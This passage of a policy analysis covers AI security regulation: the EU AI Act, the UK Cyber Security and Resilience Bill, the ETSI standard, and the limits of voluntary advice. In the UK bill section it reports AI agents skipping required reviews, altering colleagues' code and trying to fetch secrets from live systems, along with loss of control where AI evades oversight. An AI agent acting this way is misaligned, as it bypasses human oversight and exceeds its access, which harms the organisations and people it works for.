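The second group is general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires developers to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, test the model against attacks, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026.

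The Act might not have covered all of the July attack on Hugging Face, even if OpenAI's tests had taken place in Europe. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so OpenAI's unreleased research model could be exempt. GPT-5.6 Sol would be harder to exempt because it was already available to customers.

Under the Act, each country chooses the authorities that supervise high-risk systems, and the Commission supervises general-purpose models. The Act doesn't make BSI or ANSSI a regulator of AI, but the two agencies could still gain influence through their certification work. If the EU recognises a cybersecurity certification scheme for this purpose, a system certified under it will count as meeting the security part of Article 15.

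Companies can't assume that following the ETSI standard satisfies the Act. ETSI maps its categories to the Act's "providers" and "deployers", but EVS lists no directives or regulations connected to the standard. A company that meets the standard may therefore have useful evidence of good security but no legal presumption that it complies with the Act.

### The UK bill

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, but it has had binding security rules since 2018 for essential services such as hospitals, energy and transport. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced on 12 November 2025, would extend them to more organisations. Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* lists these as larger IT service providers, data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt (ten if they serve only their owner), and companies that remotely control large amounts of electricity. Regulators could also designate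 a company as a "critical supplier" if its failure could seriously disrupt the economy or daily life.

The bill would give the NCSC information rather than powers. As introduced, it would require regulated organisations to give notice of a significant incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours, with copies to the NCSC. Sector regulators would remain responsible for enforcement. For data centres, the regulator would be Ofcom, the communications regulator, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*.

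AI agents came into the bill late. On 12 October 2026 the government said it would consider how the bill could address loss of control, in which AI systems evade human oversight, and the reporting of near misses (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). It also asked the NCSC and the AI Security Institute to work out how to respond to incidents involving agents. The AI minister explained in a statement to Parliament that "We cannot rely solely on the companies developing these technologies" to assess the risks (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

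A week later the government tabled an amendment to help it learn how AI security incidents happen. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry will follow, so the government has yet to decide many of the details.

Critics disagree about whether the new clause goes too far or not far enough. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, warns that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Miller, a writer at the company HelmGuard, argues in the opinion article *Cyber security* that the clause is too weak. He says the government could gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent, but companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all.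 The minister, asked by an MP for an example of what the clause would cover, said he might have to write to her with an answer.

Both criticisms may be right. A minister can have wide powers to ask for information and still not know when to use them, because nobody has to report the early signs. Miller describes how HelmGuard's own agents skipped required reviews, changed colleagues' code and, in one case, tried to fetch secrets from live systems. The company's defences stopped that attempt, so there was no incident. A reporting duty would need to cover near misses like this one and OpenAI's early warnings in May and June.

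Another part of the bill would require technology providers to tell customers about significant incidents (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026). This wouldn't necessarily help another organisation in Services Australia's position, because an agent can break into the systems of an organisation that has never been a customer of the agent's developer.

The government opposed stronger proposals, including a single regulator for cyber resilience and a "kill switch" amendment that would have let the state intervene if an AI model malfunctioned or someone turned it into a weapon. The House of Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November. At the end of that month, IBTimes UK still described the bill as one the government planned to pass.

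### Who follows the advice?

There is little evidence on whether companies have heard of the code, say they follow it, or are more secure because of it. Each of these questions needs different evidence.

The UK government's best-known figure is the 80% support for its plan for a code followed by a global standard, from its consultation on a draft of the code between 15 May and 9 August 2024. DSIT's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI* counts 123 responses, so about 98 respondents were in favour. Most respondents were organisations, including industry associations, that had chosen to reply. DSIT reported 83% to 90% support for each of 12 principles, but the final code has 13.

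Someone who supports a voluntary code hasn't promised to follow it. Companies may even support one *because* it is voluntary.

DSIT also published a survey of businesses in May 2024, which found that nearly half of those using AI or planning to use it had no AI-specific security practices. The survey relied on companies' own reports and predates the code. Repeating it could show whether more companies now report such practices, but not whether the code caused the change.

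The annual Cyber Security Breaches Survey doesn't fill the gap, because its figures count the breaches and attacks that businesses identify. Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* reports from the 2025/26 edition that 43% of businesses had identified one in the previous 12 months, rising to 69% of large businesses. A company that starts logging its AI systems properly, as the code requires, may identify more attacks than before, which would make its figures worse even though its security had improved.

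No published study appears to measure whether the joint guidance, the code or the standard has made AI systems more secure. Independent assessors could investigate this by checking a sample of companies against ETSI's provisions and running simulated attacks, then repeating the same checks and attacks a year later. Comparing companies that had adopted the standard with similar ones that hadn't would help to separate its effect from general improvements in security.

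### CISA's reduced staff

Voluntary advice also depends on agencies having enough staff to write it and help organisations apply it. In June 2025 Axios reported that CISA had lost about 1,000 people, nearly a third of its workforce, since President Trump returned to office. The White House proposed cutting $491 million from the agency's 2026 budget, although Congress makes the final decision.

The cuts haven't visibly reduced CISA's output on AI. It issued or co-signed at least seven publications on the subject between May and December 2026, more than in 2025. They include the guidance on agents, the advisory on distillation and three documents from October.

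However, counting publications is a poor way to measure an agency's capacity. CISA wrote most of these with other agencies, which may have done much of the drafting. The count also leaves out work that takes more staff, such as visiting a water company or helping a hospital after a break-in. The cuts may have harmed that work more than the supply of published advice. CISA's apparent silence after the Hugging Face intrusion could have been deliberate rather than the result of a staff shortage.

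### The case for and against voluntary advice

Voluntary advice has come faster than law. The NCSC published interim advice on agents five weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, while the UK bill was still not law more than a year after its introduction. The text of voluntary advice is also easy to reuse across borders. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the standard to the 2023 guidelines and the UK code. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes it as the first global standard to set minimum security requirements for AI across its whole life cycle.

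The text has spread, but nobody has shown that practice has followed. A standard can reach Estonia within a month without any developer there changing how it trains a model.

The standard also leaves much to the companies that use it. Developers must give confidential model weights "proportionate" protection, but the standard has no equivalent of RAND's five levels to define which attackers that protection should stop. Organisations that run AI systems can take into account the cost of a control and their own "corporate risk tolerance". This flexibility makes sense for a small firm with a chatbot but is less reassuring for a frontier developer, because much of the harm from a stolen model or an escaped agent would fall on people who never agreed to the developer's tolerance for risk.

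The terms "appropriate" and "adequate" in the AI Act are even vaguer than ETSI's provisions, so a law doesn't automatically solve this problem. But the Act lets a regulator demand evidence and disagree with a company about whether it has done enough, whereas under a voluntary standard the company can decide for itself unless a customer insists on an outside assessment. The regulator will still need detailed technical standards to judge whether a company has done enough, so the agencies' work is useful to lawmakers even if few companies adopt it voluntarily.

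Voluntary arrangements are weakest when a company or another government changes its mind. According to TechRadar, President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 not to share their latest models with British testers until American laboratories had tested them. The British government says it has since worked with the White House to keep its access. Lord Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, proposed giving the AI Security Institute statutory powers, which would strengthen its claim to test models before release. An American company could still face conflicting demands from the British and American governments.

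Voluntary advice is a reasonable start for most organisations. A hospital, for example, has reasons to protect its records and often lacks only the knowledge to do so. The argument for legal duties is much stronger for frontier developers, because they already have the expertise and outsiders suffer much of the harm when their security fails.
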